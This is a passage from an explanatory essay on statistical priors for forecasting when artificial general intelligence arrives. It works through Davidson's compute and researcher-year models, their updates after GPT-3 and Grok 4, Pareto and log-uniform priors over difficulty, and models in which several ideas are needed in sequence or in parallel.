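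He starts the count at the compute that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of $10^{11}$, and the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, cost $4.6 million and used about 3×10²³ FLOP. The lower price and higher spending together make 17.7 tenfold increases. He expects the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considers two cases for spending on the largest run, $100 million and $100 billion. Including the price fall, these add 3.3 and 6.3 tenfold increases.

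Measured this way, a first-trial probability of 1/300 with $X=5$ means that the median requirement, judged in 1956, was 27.3 tenfold increases, or roughly 10³³ FLOP. The forecasts follow from the same formula as before:

$$\frac{3.3}{27.3+17.7+3.3}\approx 7\%, \qquad \frac{6.3}{27.3+17.7+6.3}\approx 12\%$$

The table gives the published results. (The original heads its second half "$100 million" as well, which is a misprint for $100 billion.)

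| First-trial probability (calendar year) | $100 million, X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 | $100 billion, X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15% | 11% | 8.7% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

With $X=1$, even someone who gave AGI only a 3% chance in the field's first century would give it an 8% chance by 2036 if spending reaches $100 billion. The exchange rate therefore needs more evidence than one image benchmark.

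A more recent figure makes $X$ look less certain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is 9.5 doublings of efficiency in seven years. If researcher-years grew at 11% a year, they doubled once and $X$ is about 9. But if the researchers who matter are those at the leading companies, and their number doubled every year, researcher-years doubled about seven times and $X$ is only 1.3. So $X$ could fall almost anywhere in the table's range, depending on who counts as an AI researcher.

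Both versions also attribute all of the efficiency gain to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Some of the efficiency gain must have come from those experiments, which is a reason to choose a lower $X$, and that gives a higher chance of AGI.

Davidson's 15% comes from averaging the $X=5$ result with three others:

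| Basis of the compute model | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior carried over from researchers, X = 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Even odds by the compute of a human brain's first thirty years | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even odds by the compute of evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform distribution (equal probability for each tenfold range) | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

He assumes the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 10²⁴ FLOP over thirty years. The evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems. It is far more pessimistic, yet it gives a higher chance by 2036.

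The start date explains this. In the evolution model, AGI is impossible until someone trains a system with 10²¹ FLOP, about what a brain uses in two weeks. Developers had passed that point only recently, so there were hardly any failures to count. The log-uniform model starts at the same point. Nearly two-thirds of the 15% therefore comes from models that discard almost all of the record since 1956. A forecaster who keeps the 1956 start gets about 11% when counting trials in compute and 8% when counting them in researchers.

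### What happened to the inputs after 2020

Davidson's forecast of compute has already proved too low. In his central case, the largest run costs $1 billion by 2036. With cheaper hardware, that buys about 6.5×10²⁷ FLOP, or 4.3 tenfold increases over GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is 3.2 tenfold increases in five years, three-quarters of what he expected in sixteen, and nearly all the growth in his $100 million case. At the same pace, the largest run would pass his central forecast for 2036 in 2027 and his $100 billion forecast around 2030.

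It doesn't follow that AGI by 2036 is now more likely than he thought. Each increase in compute used up some of the trials he had counted, and they all failed. On the $X=5$ prior, the chance that the next tenfold increase brings AGI was 2.2% after GPT-3 and is 2.0% after Grok 4. If the largest run reaches his $100 billion case by 2036, about 3.1 tenfold increases remain, and they give

$$\frac{3.1}{27.3+20.9+3.1} \approx 6\%$$

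In 2020 the same case gave 12%, so the forecast for the same deadline has halved, even though compute grew much faster than expected. A forecaster who believes the new pace will last can offset this only by forecasting much larger runs. Eleven more years at the 2020–2025 pace would mean seven tenfold increases in compute. On his price forecast, cheaper hardware would provide only 1.4 of them, so spending would have to rise about 500,000-fold. Even the equivalent of a run that cost $100 million in 2025 would cost $50 trillion.

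The model based on thirty years of brain activity has had a sharper test, because Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute at which that model gave even odds of AGI. Under that prior, AGI had a 53% chance of arriving by the time anyone trained a system that large. Its absence is unsurprising only because the prior has such a long tail, and a forecaster who firmly believed the brain figure would have had to abandon it.

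The stock of AI chips is closer to the total compute that Davidson would have liked to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. They also cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. This doesn't show that Davidson's 11% is also a large underestimate, because the figures describe different groups. Many of the people the companies hired already worked on AI elsewhere, so hiring them didn't add researchers to the field, and not all of the companies' employees do research.

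The cumulative count also responds slowly to a sudden expansion. If the whole field had grown 11% a year until 2022 and then 2.5-fold a year for three years, the workforce would be more than fifteen times larger, but total researcher-years would have risen only 2.7-fold. In Davidson's units, those three years would contain about 23 ordinary years of trials, compared with 7 if growth had stayed at 11%.

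### Counting research done by AI systems

Both of the newer figures leave out the work that AI systems do in AI research. The simplest correction is to count that work as extra researchers. If AI systems do a quarter of the work and people do as much as before, the effective number of researchers rises by a third. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads, but a share of tasks can greatly overstate the labour added, because AI is cheap enough that a company may give it many tasks it would never have paid a person to do.

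Even if the fraction were right, a single increase of that size has little effect in Davidson's model. A permanent one-third increase in the effective workforce raises the number of trials a year by a third at first, but the effect fades as the larger yearly additions build up a larger total. Together, the extra trials equal about seven ordinary years' worth and add little more than one percentage point to the chance of AGI, spread over decades. AI labour has to keep growing faster than the human workforce to make a lasting difference.

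Cunningham and colleagues instead combine human researchers, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one measure, research effort, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. If a third of spending goes on people, as one study found for the cost of training models, and staff grow 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, research effort triples every year. This estimate is rough, because no company publishes how much compute it uses to run AI systems that do research, and shares of training cost may not match shares of all research spending.

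Their main concern is feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This affects the derivation of Davidson's trial directly. Suppose the help from AI adds $\eta$ to the exponent in Jones's equation:

$$\dot A = \delta L A^{\varphi+\eta}$$

While $\varphi+\eta$ is below 1, technology is still a power of total human research, but the power rises to $1/(1-\varphi-\eta)$. With $\varphi=0.5$ and $\eta=0.25$, the power doubles from 2 to 4, so each 1% rise in human researcher-years eventually brings about twice the percentage increase in trials as before. If $\varphi+\eta$ exceeds 1, technology accelerates even with a fixed workforce, so human researcher-years no longer measure progress and can't be used to count trials.

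Cunningham and colleagues estimate how near that point is. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and find that acceleration sustains itself if a one-point rise makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and is rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

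In their equation the strength of the feedback is proportional to this figure, so 9% gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needs. With constant exponents, $\eta$ is then $0.6(1-\varphi)$, and the power of total research rises by a factor of $1/(1-0.6)$, or 2.5. With Davidson's 1/300 prior, 11% growth, and no AGI by the end of 2026, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 5.0% without the feedback and 11.6% if its full effect applied from the first day. The second figure is an upper limit for feedback of that strength, since the effect would take years to build up.

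These extra trials also may not be the right kind. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that matter to the wider economy, and show that the narrow skills can accelerate without the broad ones. AGI needs the broad ones. The paper also describes spurts of progress that run out. If a training method has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute can fall by at most half.

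They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. A missing idea for AGI is probably more like a new architecture. Experiments could also delay its discovery, because if testing ideas takes a lot of compute, adding AI researchers without adding compute produces a queue of untested ideas. Studies of how far research labour can replace experimental compute have so far been inconclusive.

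### Faster growth, slower growth and saturation

The table shows how changes in the effective workforce, human or AI, would affect the forecast. It assumes the 1/300 prior, 11% growth up to the end of 2026 and no AGI by then.

| Effective researchers after 2026 | AGI in 2027–2036 | AGI in 2036, if it has not come before |
|---|---|---|
| Number stays constant | 3.5% | 0.25% |
| Grow 4.3% a year | 4.0% | 0.34% |
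| Grow 11% a year | 5.0% | 0.50% |
| Grow 30% a year | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Double every year | 20% | 2.8% |

When the workforce stops growing, trials continue but become rarer. After long growth at 11% a year, all past research equals about ten years of work by the present workforce. A constant workforce adds about a tenth to that total in the first year and only a twentieth a decade later, so the yearly chance of a discovery halves in ten years.

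The effect is much larger over longer periods. Davidson considers a case in which the number of researchers grows at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. In that case, the researcher-year model gives a 51% probability that AGI takes more than 10,000 years, compared with 3% in the calendar-year model with the same first-trial probability. Nearly everyone expects the field to stop growing eventually. The researcher-year model therefore raises the chance of AGI by 2036 but also makes it much more likely that AGI does not arrive within any period people plan for.

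The bottom row of the table assumes about a thousand times as many effective researchers by 2036, which only AI systems could supply. This expansion multiplies the ten-year chance of AGI by four. If every researcher-year counted equally and the median requirement equalled all the research done by 2026, the same expansion would make AGI 99% likely. People who disagree about whether automated research will bring AGI within a few years may therefore agree about how much work AI systems will do. They may instead disagree about whether a thousand times more work gives a thousand times more chances or, as in the Jones derivation, about ten more doublings.

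Trials measured by compute can stop more abruptly. In Davidson's definition, a trial happens only when someone trains a system with more compute than anyone has used before, so if the records stop, the chance of AGI falls to zero. With the $X=5$ prior after Grok 4, growth of 3.3-fold a year gives a yearly chance of about 1.1%. If spending levelled off and only the falling price of hardware produced new records, the chance would drop to about 0.26%. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute. A developer who trained many systems at the present record size, or moved all spare compute into experiments, would also add no trials under this definition. That is hard to believe if AGI depends on a missing idea that an experiment might reveal.

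Neither input is independent of progress. Companies buy more chips when AI systems earn money, and Davidson calls a $100 billion training run plausible only if smaller ones have shown promising results. Fast growth in the field is also evidence that earlier research went well, and he lists as a drawback of every researcher-based definition that it ignores this evidence. The forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 gets a yearly report with nothing about what AI systems can do, but if it shows that spending on the largest run has risen from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions, she can guess that the last few runs were worth the money.

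## Pareto and log-uniform priors over unknown difficulty

A forecaster who counts trials has to decide what a trial is and how likely the first one was to succeed. She can avoid both questions by asking how much total effort the problem needs. In an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt gives every problem a difficulty $D$, the total effort needed to solve it. Researchers solve the problem when their effort reaches $D$ and have no partial solution before then. The outcome doesn't depend on luck, but nobody knows $D$ beforehand.

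He has in mind one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture or producing a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well. Splitting a one-off problem into parts seldom makes its difficulty easier to estimate, because a single part may contain nearly all of it.

### A belief with no preferred scale

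Someone with no idea how large $D$ is has no reason to prefer one unit of effort to another. Her belief should have the same shape in researcher-months as in researcher-years. If $f$ is the density of her belief, then stretching the scale by any factor $c$ may only multiply the density by a constant:

$$f(cD) = g(c)\,f(D)$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $c$, set $c=1$, and write $k$ for $-g'(1)$:

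$$D\,f'(D) = -k\,f(D), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(D) \propto D^{-k}$$

Power laws, $D^{-k}$, are the only scale-free densities, but scale invariance does not determine $k$. Each tenfold range of difficulty gets $10^{1-k}$ times the weight of the range below it. If $k$ is 2, a problem is a tenth as likely to need 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years as 100 to 1,000. Only $k=1$ gives every range the same weight, which suits someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude. This density, $1/D$, represents the same lack of knowledge as the $1/\lambda$ prior that Sevilla and Erdil put on a discovery rate, since a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the rate is also uniform in the logarithm of the typical wait.

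It also has the same defect, since its weights add up to infinity. If researchers have spent effort $z$ without success, the forecaster can rule out every difficulty below $z$, but infinitely many ranges remain above it. Any finite amount of further effort covers a vanishing share of them, so she would have to give success a probability of zero. To get a forecast, she must either make the weights shrink as difficulty rises or set an upper bound on difficulty.

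### The Pareto distribution

Shrinking weights require $k$ above 1, so write $k=1+a$ with $a>0$. After effort $z$ has failed, the chance that the problem needs more than $y$ is

$$P(D>y \mid D>z) = \frac{\int_y^\infty D^{-1-a}\,dD}{\int_z^\infty D^{-1-a}\,dD} = \left(\frac{z}{y}\right)^a$$

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent $a$. A gamma prior over an unknown hazard also produces this power-law tail. Setting $y=2z$ gives a chance of $1-2^{-a}$ that success comes before total effort doubles. This chance is the same after ten researcher-years as after ten million.

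| Exponent $a$ | Success within 10% more effort | Before effort doubles | Before effort grows tenfold | Mean total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 29% | 68% | infinite |
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 90% | infinite |
| 2 | 17% | 75% | 99% | $2z$ |

The hazard per unit of effort is $a/z$. It falls as effort accumulates, because each further unit is a smaller fraction of the total.

The mean is $az/(a-1)$ when $a$ is above 1 and infinite otherwise. When $a=1$, each successive doubling of effort is half as likely to contain the amount the problem needs, but the amounts in it are twice as large. Every doubling therefore adds the same amount to the mean, and the doublings continue without limit. Ord warns that an infinite mean depends entirely on durations far beyond anything observed, which some process outside the model might cut off. He is more comfortable using the distribution to estimate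 medians or the 90th percentile.

A scale-invariant prior gives the same forecast whether time is measured in years or months, but the forecast can change if effort is measured in researcher-years instead of calendar years. Take $a=1$ and seventy years without AGI. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10/80, or 12.5%. If effort is measured in total researcher-years, and these grow 11% a year, the total multiplies by 2.8 over the same ten years and the chance is 65%. If effort is measured by the size of the largest training run, which grew about 1,700-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025, the chance at that growth rate passes 90% in under two years.

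The last forecast has already failed. A forecaster who held it when OpenAI trained GPT-3 would have put the chance of reaching Grok 4's training compute without AGI at 1 in 1,700. Either the exponent for compute is far below 1 or the prior should be on a quantity other than compute, and we can't use the argument from scale invariance to tell which.

### Where an exponent might come from

Many people know the Pareto with $a=1$ as the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Benoît Mandelbrot named it after Lindy's, a delicatessen where comedians were said to predict how long a career would last. Ord collects several processes that generate power-law waits with different exponents.

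If the hazard is constant but unknown, and the forecaster spreads her belief evenly over hazards from zero up to some maximum, the wait has a power-law tail with an exponent of 1. If the hazard rises in proportion to time and she is equally unsure of its scale, the exponent is 2. Nassim Taleb proposed a process in which an object's robustness varies at random until it falls to a fatal minimum, which gives an exponent of 0.5. The power law in the unknown-hazard cases requires that the hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is sure that the yearly chance of finding the missing idea is at least 0.1%, the tail becomes an ordinary exponential after enough centuries.

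The astrophysicist Richard Gott gives a separate argument for an exponent of 1. He starts from the $1/D$ prior over a total lifespan and multiplies it by $1/D$ again, because an observer arriving at a random moment is less likely to find a long-lived thing at any particular age. The density becomes $1/D^2$, which is a Pareto with $a=1$. The forecast depends entirely on the second factor, since the $1/D$ prior alone gives a probability of zero that the thing will end by any given date.

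*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* disputes that second factor. It argues that Gott's rule holds for any prior as long as the observer does not know the present age, and that learning the age removes the rule's predictive power. AGI forecasters know the age because they count from 1956.

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays running on Broadway the day his paper appeared in 1993, giving each a 95% interval for its total run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. But each interval allows the remaining run to be anything from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. For AGI, after seventy years of work, that means a remaining wait of between 1.8 and 2,730 years. Ord also shows that the prediction "it will last at least as long again" is right half the time, whatever the true pattern of lifespans, if it is made at every moment of every life, because it is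 correct throughout the first half of each life. This is true even of people, although the rule predicts eighty more years for an eighty-year-old. Gott's success with plays is therefore no evidence that their runs follow a Pareto distribution.

### Forecasting the end of ignorance

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) was the first application of the Pareto distribution to AGI. It predicts when researchers will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI will arrive. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Benja Fallenstein was a research associate, quotes their comparison with an aircraft, in which they predict when AI "will start taxiing to the runway", not when it takes off.

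An online summary of the paper lists dimensional analysis, stable distributions and Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard as its reasons for the Pareto. The dimensional argument is easy to reconstruct. The answer to "how much longer?" is a number of years, and an ignorant forecaster knows only one number of years, the time $t$ that has already passed. Her chance that the total wait exceeds $y$ can then depend only on the ratio $y/t$, so call it $G(y/t)$. She must get the same answer if she stops on the way at some intermediate time $s$:

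$$G\!\left(\frac{y}{t}\right) = G\!\left(\frac{s}{t}\right)G\!\left(\frac{y}{s}\right)$$

The only decreasing functions with this property are powers, $G(u)=u^{-a}$, so the wait is Pareto distributed. This again leaves the exponent open. A distribution is stable if sums of independent draws from it keep its shape. All stable distributions except the normal have power-law tails, so a wait made up of many very uneven stages could plausibly have one too.

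MIRI also quotes the practical conclusion that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, in 2013, 57 years had passed without taxiing. With $a=1$, the median remaining wait was 57 years, and the chance that taxiing would begin within ten years was 15%. A normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of twenty years puts that chance under 1%.

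If taxiing always comes before take-off, the chance of AGI by some date can't exceed the chance that taxiing has begun by then. Suppose that taxiing hasn't begun by the end of 2026, and that AGI would take ten years of ordinary engineering once it does. With $a=1$, there is a 12.5% chance that taxiing begins by 2036, and so a 12.5% chance of AGI by 2046.

Unlike AGI, the start of taxiing has no obvious test, so forecasters could disagree about whether the wait for it is over. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence for anyone to know when AI will start to transform the world. On that view, the wait is still going on. A researcher who believes she can already chart the path to AGI would say the wait has ended, and would not use the Pareto distribution.

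### Counting insights

Effort could also be measured as a number of ideas. The Median Group, a research group, built an interactive model that measures it this way. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the premise that progress relies on accumulating insights. The group defines insights as fundamental advances that improve what a system can do without using more resources. It listed major insights from the history of AI and asks the user what percentage of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made.

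A Pareto distribution over the number of insights turns that percentage into an exponent. If the user's median guess is that researchers have found a fraction $q$ of what AGI needs, then $q^a = 1/2$, so

$$a = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/q)}$$

Suppose that insights have arrived at a steady rate since 1956 and continue to do so.

| Median guess at the fraction found | Exponent | AGI within ten years | Median remaining wait |
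|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 34% | 17.5 years |
| 50% | 1 | 12.5% | 70 years |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.9% | 630 years |

The model takes its pace from the list of past insights and nearly everything else from the user's guess. Davidson does not let his isolated forecaster make such a guess.

The Pareto prior removes one worry about counting. If a historian splits every insight into three, the number found and the number needed both triple, and the forecast stays the same. Uneven counting is a more serious problem. Historians remember small recent advances better than small old ones, so a list compiled today probably makes the pace of discovery appear to rise. A count also omits whether researchers can look for the remaining insights in parallel, which matters too.

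### An upper bound instead of an exponent

Cotton-Barratt prefers to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of difficulty between two bounds. He argues that someone unsure even of the order of magnitude must have a fairly smooth and wide distribution on a logarithmic scale, so a uniform distribution on that scale is a reasonable approximation. In his illustration, the approximation is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

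If effort $z$ has failed and the upper bound is $D_{max}$, the chance of success before effort reaches $y$ is the share of the remaining logarithmic distance that $y$ covers:

$$P(D<y \mid D>z) = \frac{\ln(y/z)}{\ln(D_{max}/z)}$$

Under a log-uniform prior, the chance of success in the next doubling is one divided by the number of doublings left before the upper bound. It is 10% with ten left, 20% with five left, and 100% with one left. The lower bound doesn't affect this chance, because failure has already ruled out the difficulties near it. Under a Pareto prior, the chance per doubling would stay the same.

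The hazard per unit of effort is $1/(z\ln(D_{max}/z))$. Like the Pareto's $a/z$, it falls at first, but it starts to rise once effort passes about 37% of the upper bound. Comparing the two formulas shows that at any moment the log-uniform prior has the same hazard as a Pareto with exponent

$$a = \frac{1}{\ln(D_{max}/z)}$$

An upper bound of a million times the effort so far is equivalent to an exponent of 0.07, and a bound of a thousand times the effort so far to an exponent of 0.14. An exponent of 1 is equivalent to believing that the problem needs at most 2.7 times the effort so far, which is a confident belief about a problem of unknown difficulty.

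Cotton-Barratt suggests that people may find it easier to estimate a bound than an exponent. Errors in the bound also have little effect on the forecast, which depends only on the bound's logarithm. If the bound is a hundred times present effort, the next doubling of effort has a 15% chance of success. If it is a million times present effort, the chance is 5%, so a ten-thousand-fold increase in the bound reduces the chance by a factor of three.

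### Davidson's compute example

Davidson applies a log-uniform prior to the compute used in the largest training run. He takes both bounds from the biological landmarks in his other compute models. The lower bound, $10^{21}$ FLOP, is two weeks of a brain's activity, because he expects developers to run an AGI for at least that long to check that it works. The upper bound, $10^{41}$ FLOP, is Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the compute used by evolution. He assigns 20% to AGI needing more than the upper bound and spreads the other 80% evenly over the twenty tenfold ranges between the bounds, which puts 4% on each.

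GPT-3 had used about 2.5 of those ranges by 2020, which leaves 90% of the original belief. The 3.3 and 6.3 further tenfold increases that he expected by 2036 in his $100 million and $100 billion cases then carry these chances:

$$\frac{0.04\times 3.3}{0.90}\approx 15\%, \qquad \frac{0.04\times 6.3}{0.90}\approx 28\%$$

He gives 15% and 29%, and he recommends the log-uniform version to anyone who thinks AGI is very likely by the time compute reaches the evolutionary estimate. His own framework can't represent such an end-point.

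At Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, compute had crossed 5.7 of the twenty tenfold ranges. Those ranges held 23% of the original probability, so each further tenfold increase now has a $0.04/0.77$, or about 5%, chance of success. The table compares this with the prior Davidson carries over from research effort, using his first-trial probability of 1/300 and treating five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research.

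| Largest run so far without AGI | Next tenfold increase, log-uniform with 20% beyond | Next tenfold increase, log-uniform with nothing beyond | Next tenfold increase, prior carried over from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP (GPT-3) | 4.4% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP (Grok 4) | 5.2% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| $10^{30}$ FLOP | 6.3% | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| $10^{35}$ FLOP | 9.1% | 17% | 1.7% |
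| $10^{40}$ FLOP | 17% | 100% | 1.6% |

The same failures raise the estimate in the two log-uniform columns and lower it in the last, so people who agree about all past training runs can still revise their estimates in opposite directions. The log-uniform priors put a fixed upper bound on difficulty, and each failure leaves fewer possibilities below it. Without that bound, failure mainly suggests that the problem is harder than expected.

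Even so, the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen on the log-uniform model. Reaching the compute in Davidson's $100 billion case would now take 3.1 more tenfold increases, which gives a 16% chance of AGI, down from his 29%. The chance per tenfold increase has risen, but this offsets only a little of the effect of having fewer increases left.

While compute grows at a steady percentage rate, a log-uniform prior over compute is a uniform prior over dates. At the 2020–2025 pace, the compute used in the largest training run would grow tenfold about every nineteen months. The forecaster's current probability would then be 3.3% for each year until 2047 and 26% for later or never. If growth came only from hardware getting cheaper at the rate Davidson expected, the probability would be about 0.65% for each year, and the largest run would take more than a century to reach the prior's upper bound.

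### Who sets the bounds

The forecaster sets the bounds, and the upper one affects the result more. The chance for the next tenfold increase after Grok 4 is 4.8% with a lower bound of $10^{15}$ FLOP and 5.4% with one of $10^{24}$. It is 8.5% with an upper bound of $10^{35}$ and 3.3% with one of $10^{50}$. All four figures place 20% of the probability beyond the upper bound. That share matters about as much as the upper bound, since raising it to 50% lowers the chance to 2.9%.

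Davidson says that he doesn't literally believe any of the biological comparisons, so $10^{41}$ is a convenient reference point rather than a measured limit. His 20% probability that AGI needs more than this evolutionary estimate is also a judgement, and it rises as smaller amounts of compute fail to produce AGI. After Grok 4, a forecaster who started with his numbers should raise it to 26%.

### Is difficulty Pareto distributed?

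Cotton-Barratt finds it hard to see how to derive the Pareto distribution's exponent from first principles, and hopes to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. An estimate based only on solved problems would be too high, because it would leave out the unsolved ones.

The list of mathematical conjectures that AI Impacts compiled avoids that bias by including open ones. At first sight it counts against the Pareto. If waits in years followed one, conjectures that had been open for a century would be resolved at half the rate of those open for fifty years, but the data fit a constant 0.59% a year. The amount of mathematics being done has grown, however, and that changes the comparison. Suppose the total work ever done in mathematics grows at a steady rate $g$, from $R_0$ when someone states a conjecture to $R$ after $t$ years. Then $R = R_0e^{gt}$, and a constant yearly hazard $\lambda$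 gives

$$e^{-\lambda t} = \left(\frac{R_0}{R}\right)^{\lambda/g}$$

This is a Pareto distribution over total effort, with exponent $\lambda/g$. If mathematics grows 2% a year, the rate at which Hisano and Sornette found new conjectures appearing, the exponent is about 0.3. The data are compatible with Pareto-distributed difficulty but don't establish it, because the calculation counts all earlier mathematics as effort towards each conjecture, and because Hisano and Sornette could not distinguish a constant hazard from several other shapes.

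By the same algebra, Davidson's researcher-year model implies that the total research required for AGI is Pareto distributed if every 1% rise in total research has a known, constant chance of producing AGI. Davidson treats that chance as unknown, so in effect he has a Pareto with an uncertain exponent, and each failure lowers his estimate of the exponent. The table compares three exponents, assuming 11% annual growth in total research and no AGI by the end of 2026.

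| Exponent for total research | Basis | AGI before total research doubles | AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "As long again", applied to research | 50% | 65% |
| 0.3 | Conjectures, with mathematics growing 2% a year | 19% | 27% |
| 0.05 | Davidson's 1/300 prior after seventy years of failure | 3.4% | 5% |

The three rows all use power laws for the same quantity, but their probabilities of AGI in the next decade differ by up to a factor of thirteen. The first row gives the highest probability, even though people choose its exponent to represent ignorance.

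### When ignorance is the wrong description

Cotton-Barratt offers a rough test for whether a forecaster doesn't know the order of magnitude. Before work begins, she should put no more than about 30% on any single tenfold range of difficulty. A log-uniform prior passes if it covers at least 3.3 tenfold ranges, so Davidson's compute prior passes easily. A Pareto that begins at the smallest effort that could succeed passes only if its exponent is below about 0.15. Davidson's calendar-year prior, with its median wait of 299 years, fails because it puts 52% on a wait between 95 and 946 years. Failing means that he claims some knowledge of the wait's order of magnitude, which is not a fault in the prior, since he chose it using reference classes.

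Ord points out that Gott's argument depends on knowing nothing at all about the thing in question. Any further fact about it, or about how long similar things last, changes the forecast, which will then generally no longer follow a power law. Even Davidson's isolated forecaster has such facts, since she knows roughly how long other fields have taken to reach their goals.

The Pareto also puts its highest density at the present moment, so it always allows some chance that the next minute's work will succeed. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of fusion, where nobody knows how hard the problem is, but another $100 spent today clearly won't solve it today. He thinks overstating the chance of immediate success matters little when deciding whether to fund more research, because the money's effect on the eventual date depends mostly on the later part of the curve. The error matters more when estimating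 the chance of AGI next year, and it inflates the near-term probabilities that led Fallenstein and Mennen to favour short-term strategies.

Partial knowledge can also change the far end of the curve. Cotton-Barratt describes a problem with a slow, repetitive solution that takes a known amount of work, for which someone might still find a quicker method. A forecaster should then spread some belief over the lower difficulties and concentrate the rest at the difficulty of the slow method. For AGI, the slow method might be to rerun evolution on a computer, which would take something like Cotra's $10^{41}$ FLOP. If a forecaster puts half her belief there and spreads the other half evenly over the twenty tenfold ranges below, the next tenfold increase after Grok 4 has a 2.9% chance of producing AGI, a little over half the chance under the even spread with 20% beyond.

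## Models in which several ideas are needed

The Median Group's count of insights estimates how many ideas are still to come, but not the order in which researchers can find them. In a conjunctive model, researchers can look for all the missing ideas at once, so AGI arrives with the last one and the total wait is the longest of the separate waits. In a sequential model, nobody can start on an idea until the one it builds on has been found, so the total wait is the sum of the separate waits.

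### The longest wait or the sum of the waits

Suppose idea $i$ arrives at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ once researchers can look for it. In a conjunctive model with independent ideas, AGI arrives by time $t$ only if every idea has arrived by then:

$$P(T\le t)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)$$

If the rates are equal, the mean wait is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)$$

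With $n$ ideas outstanding, the first to arrive takes $1/(n\lambda)$ on average, the next takes $1/((n-1)\lambda)$, and the last takes a full $1/\lambda$.

In a sequential model the mean wait is the sum of the separate means. If the rates are equal, the process has delivered all $n$ ideas by time $t$ exactly when a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$ has produced at least $n$ arrivals, so

$$P(T\le t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^k}{k!}$$

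This is a gamma distribution, from the family that served earlier as a prior over an unknown rate. Here it describes the wait itself. For two ideas with different rates, the formula is

$$P(T\le t)=1-\frac{\lambda_2e^{-\lambda_1t}-\lambda_1e^{-\lambda_2t}}{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$$

Suppose AGI needs three ideas in sequence and each takes eight years on average. The mean wait is 24 years. For ten years, $\lambda t$ is $10/8$, or 1.25, and the chance of having all three is

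$$1-e^{-1.25}\left(1+1.25+\frac{1.25^2}{2}\right)\approx 13\%$$

A single idea with the same 24-year mean has a 34% chance of arriving within ten years. The table also includes two conjunctive models, one with the same time per idea as the sequence and one with the same overall mean.

| Model | Mean wait | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 24 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
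| One idea | 24 years | 19% | 34% | 63% | 88% |
| Three in sequence, 8 years each | 24 years | 2.6% | 13% | 58% | 95% |
| Three in any order, 8 years each | 14.7 years | 10% | 36% | 86% | 99% |
| Three in any order, 13.1 years each | 24 years | 3.2% | 15% | 59% | 94% |

Two forecasters who both expect AGI in 24 years can therefore differ by a factor of 2.6 in the probability they give to AGI within ten years, and by a factor of seven for five years. Needing three ideas in sequence makes very early arrival unlikely because all three would have to come quickly. It also makes very late arrival unlikely because faster ideas usually offset a slow one.

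Whether researchers find the ideas in parallel or in sequence affects the forecast mostly by changing the mean wait. When the means match, the conjunctive and sequential rows hardly differ. A forecaster who is confident about the average wait can therefore almost ignore the order of discovery, but still has to account for the number of ideas.

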